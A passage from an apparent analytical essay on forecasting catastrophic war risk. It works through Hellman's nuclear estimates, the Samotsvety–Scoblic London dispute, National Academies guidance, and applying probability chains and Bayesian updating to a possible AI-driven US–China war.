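Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out crises elsewhere, such as one over Georgia. As with the preventive-war chain, it is a lower bound only if the four numbers are not too high. The result may also be too low because of how the steps are multiplied. If Kennedy meant the odds of full-scale war, the third step already includes the fourth, and multiplying by another 10 to 50 percent counts the fourth step twice. Hellman acknowledges this and says he included the extra factor to avoid seeming alarmist.

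The result spans a 25-fold range, but Hellman thinks even the low end is unacceptable. A wide range can still support a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. Engineers design a modern nuclear power plant to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. Hellman calculated in 2008 that the risk from nuclear deterrence was like that of living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

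### Two estimates for London

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) and elsewhere gave a combined estimate of 24 in a million for the risk that someone living in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The group did not recommend leaving major cities. Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America, replied with an estimate about 15 times as high.

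| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO use nuclear weapons against each other within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed residents fail to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The two sides nearly agreed on the first step, although Scoblic reached it differently. He put the chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year at 5 percent, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25 percent. Multiplying these gives 1.25 percent a year, or about 0.10 percent a month. Scoblic recommended the extra step because there have been many near-misses for conventional war between Russia and NATO, but no nuclear war between them. A conventional war would also give Londoners a warning.

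On a log scale, the second step accounts for almost half the gap. Scoblic thought 18 percent implied too much confidence that leaders could control a nuclear war once it began, and considered even odds reasonable before settling on 65 percent. The forecasters replied that uncertainty doesn't always mean 50 percent. With four possible outcomes, such as an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a strike on London, complete ignorance would give each 25 percent.

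Scoblic answered that anyone could lower the estimated chance of a strike on London by dividing the contained wars into more categories. He is right that counting categories doesn't establish the probability. An analyst of AI war would face the same problem in choosing a starting probability for "leaders choose force", because the analyst could divide the alternatives into two categories or ten.

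Much of the disagreement about the third step was over wording. Scoblic had assumed residents would try to leave only after nuclear war had started, when roads would be jammed. The forecasters meant people who followed the news closely and would leave earlier. With that interpretation, Scoblic agreed that escape was more likely. This difference had accounted for nearly a factor of three.

The individual forecasters also disagreed widely. Their estimates ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, a factor of more than a million, or from 7 to 61 in a million without the highest and lowest answers. Scoblic quotes the nuclear scholar James Acton as saying of nuclear use that he couldn't "even estimate the order of magnitude."

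London was not struck that month, but this is almost no evidence of who was right, because the chance of a strike was still only about 0.07 percent on Scoblic's numbers. The exchange is better evidence that a chain of probabilities can help a debate. Within a few messages, the two sides found that they disagreed mainly about escalation and had read one question differently.

### What the National Academies concluded

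At the request of Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Its 2023 report concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either, and that large uncertainties make the policy relevance of an overall risk figure unclear. The committee still sees value in risk analysis for clarifying assumptions and answering smaller questions, such as which of several investments would reduce a risk the most.

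The committee also lists seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. It warns that the classes can overlap and that the list is not exhaustive. It says analysts have to include every class they can think of to avoid underestimating the risk.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the study, supports using conditional probabilities when past cases are scarce, because they capture the dependence between events. It recommends grouping similar scenarios, since each added detail makes a scenario less likely. It also notes that reducing American vulnerabilities can change what adversaries do, so building stronger data centres could affect both the fourth and fifth steps.

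The committee's advice to compare risks applies well to the three-route illustration. Suppose better protection for American data centres would halve the 3 percent risk from a Chinese attack but leave the other risks unchanged. The total would fall from 8 to 6.5 percent. An agreement that slowed AI development and halved the risk on every route would lower the total to 4 percent. If all three original estimates were ten times too high, the agreement would still reduce the total more than protecting data centres would, but the case for either measure would be weaker. The comparison could change if the errors differed between routes, or if safer data centres made American leaders more willing to attack China.

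### When the chain and the check disagree

Suppose the analyst who got 7 percent for the two US–China routes also believes there is a 10 percent chance of a serious war between the two countries before 2036, and that AI would be the main cause of at most 30 percent of such wars. Those two beliefs imply at most a 3 percent chance of a war caused mainly by AI, so the analyst has to revise at least one of the estimates.

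The analyst should first check that the figures cover the same event. The chain may include a war over Taiwan in which each side also bombs the other's data centres, or the 10 percent may use a higher death toll. If the definitions match, the analyst should next examine the step with the weakest evidence, which here is probably the choice of force. Scaling every step down equally would make the figures agree without correcting the mistake.

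The check might also be wrong. If the analyst formed the 10 percent estimate when AGI seemed decades away, the chain may be a reason to raise it. An analyst who can't decide could give each estimate equal weight and report 5 percent, along with both original figures. A disagreement with another person's forecast is less serious, because it doesn't show that either person has been inconsistent.

Checking against the ceiling can catch an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low. Multiplying the low ends of each step's illustrative range gives about 0.01 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives about 6.5 percent. A total of 0.01 percent would pass every check in the table even if the true risk were 3 percent. To test a low estimate, the analyst can multiply the chance of any US–China war by the share of such wars that AI might cause. If the chance of war is 10 percent, a total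 of 0.01 percent implies that AI would cause only one in a thousand such wars. An analyst who finds that share implausibly small should raise the estimate.

### Updating as steps happen

Once a step has happened, its probability becomes 1, and the analyst estimates the remaining steps again. In the earlier example with fast and slow AI progress, the chance of a preventive attack would rise like this:

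| Steps that have happened | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| AGI comes near | 7.5% |
| Others also see one leader | 10% |
| The lead also looks decisive | 18% |
| Workable options also exist | 27% |

These figures assume that the analyst learns only that each step has happened, but in practice the analyst would also learn how. If a sudden American breakthrough brought AGI close, Chinese leaders would have more reason for alarm than if both countries had advanced together. The analyst should update the probabilities of all the routes together, because a breakthrough that makes a Chinese attack more likely could also bring an American monopoly closer.

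Some steps are hard to observe, so the evidence may be wrong. The National Academies recommend allowing for both false alarms and missed signals. Suppose the third step has a 30 percent probability. If Chinese leaders really have come to see the American lead as decisive, American intelligence has an 80 percent chance of reporting it. If they haven't, there is still a 20 percent chance of a false report. After a report, the probability that the step has happened is:

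(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

Treating the report as proof would overstate the total by more than half. If no report arrives, the probability falls to about 10 percent. Time passing without news should also lower the total, for example if 2032 ends and AGI still isn't near.

The war in Ukraine shows how differently people can update on the same events. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares nuclear risk to Russian roulette and judges that the world was pulling the trigger once every 15 years before the invasion, but once a year during the war. Samotsvety changed its estimate much less. In March it put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London at about 0.01 percent for the next month, and in October it gave about 0.02 percent for the next one to three months. The estimated monthly risk therefore doubled if the October figure covers one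 month, but fell by about a third if it covers three. An update is hard to interpret unless the new estimate covers the same length of time as the old one.

In October, Samotsvety also said it would advise leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. It estimated a 16 percent chance that Russia would use any nuclear weapon there within a year. Governments could choose similar triggers for the AI chain, such as agreeing to open emergency talks with Beijing if intelligence suggests that Chinese planners expect an American monopoly. The best trigger is a step early enough to allow time to act, which rules out waiting until Chinese leaders are deciding whether to use force.
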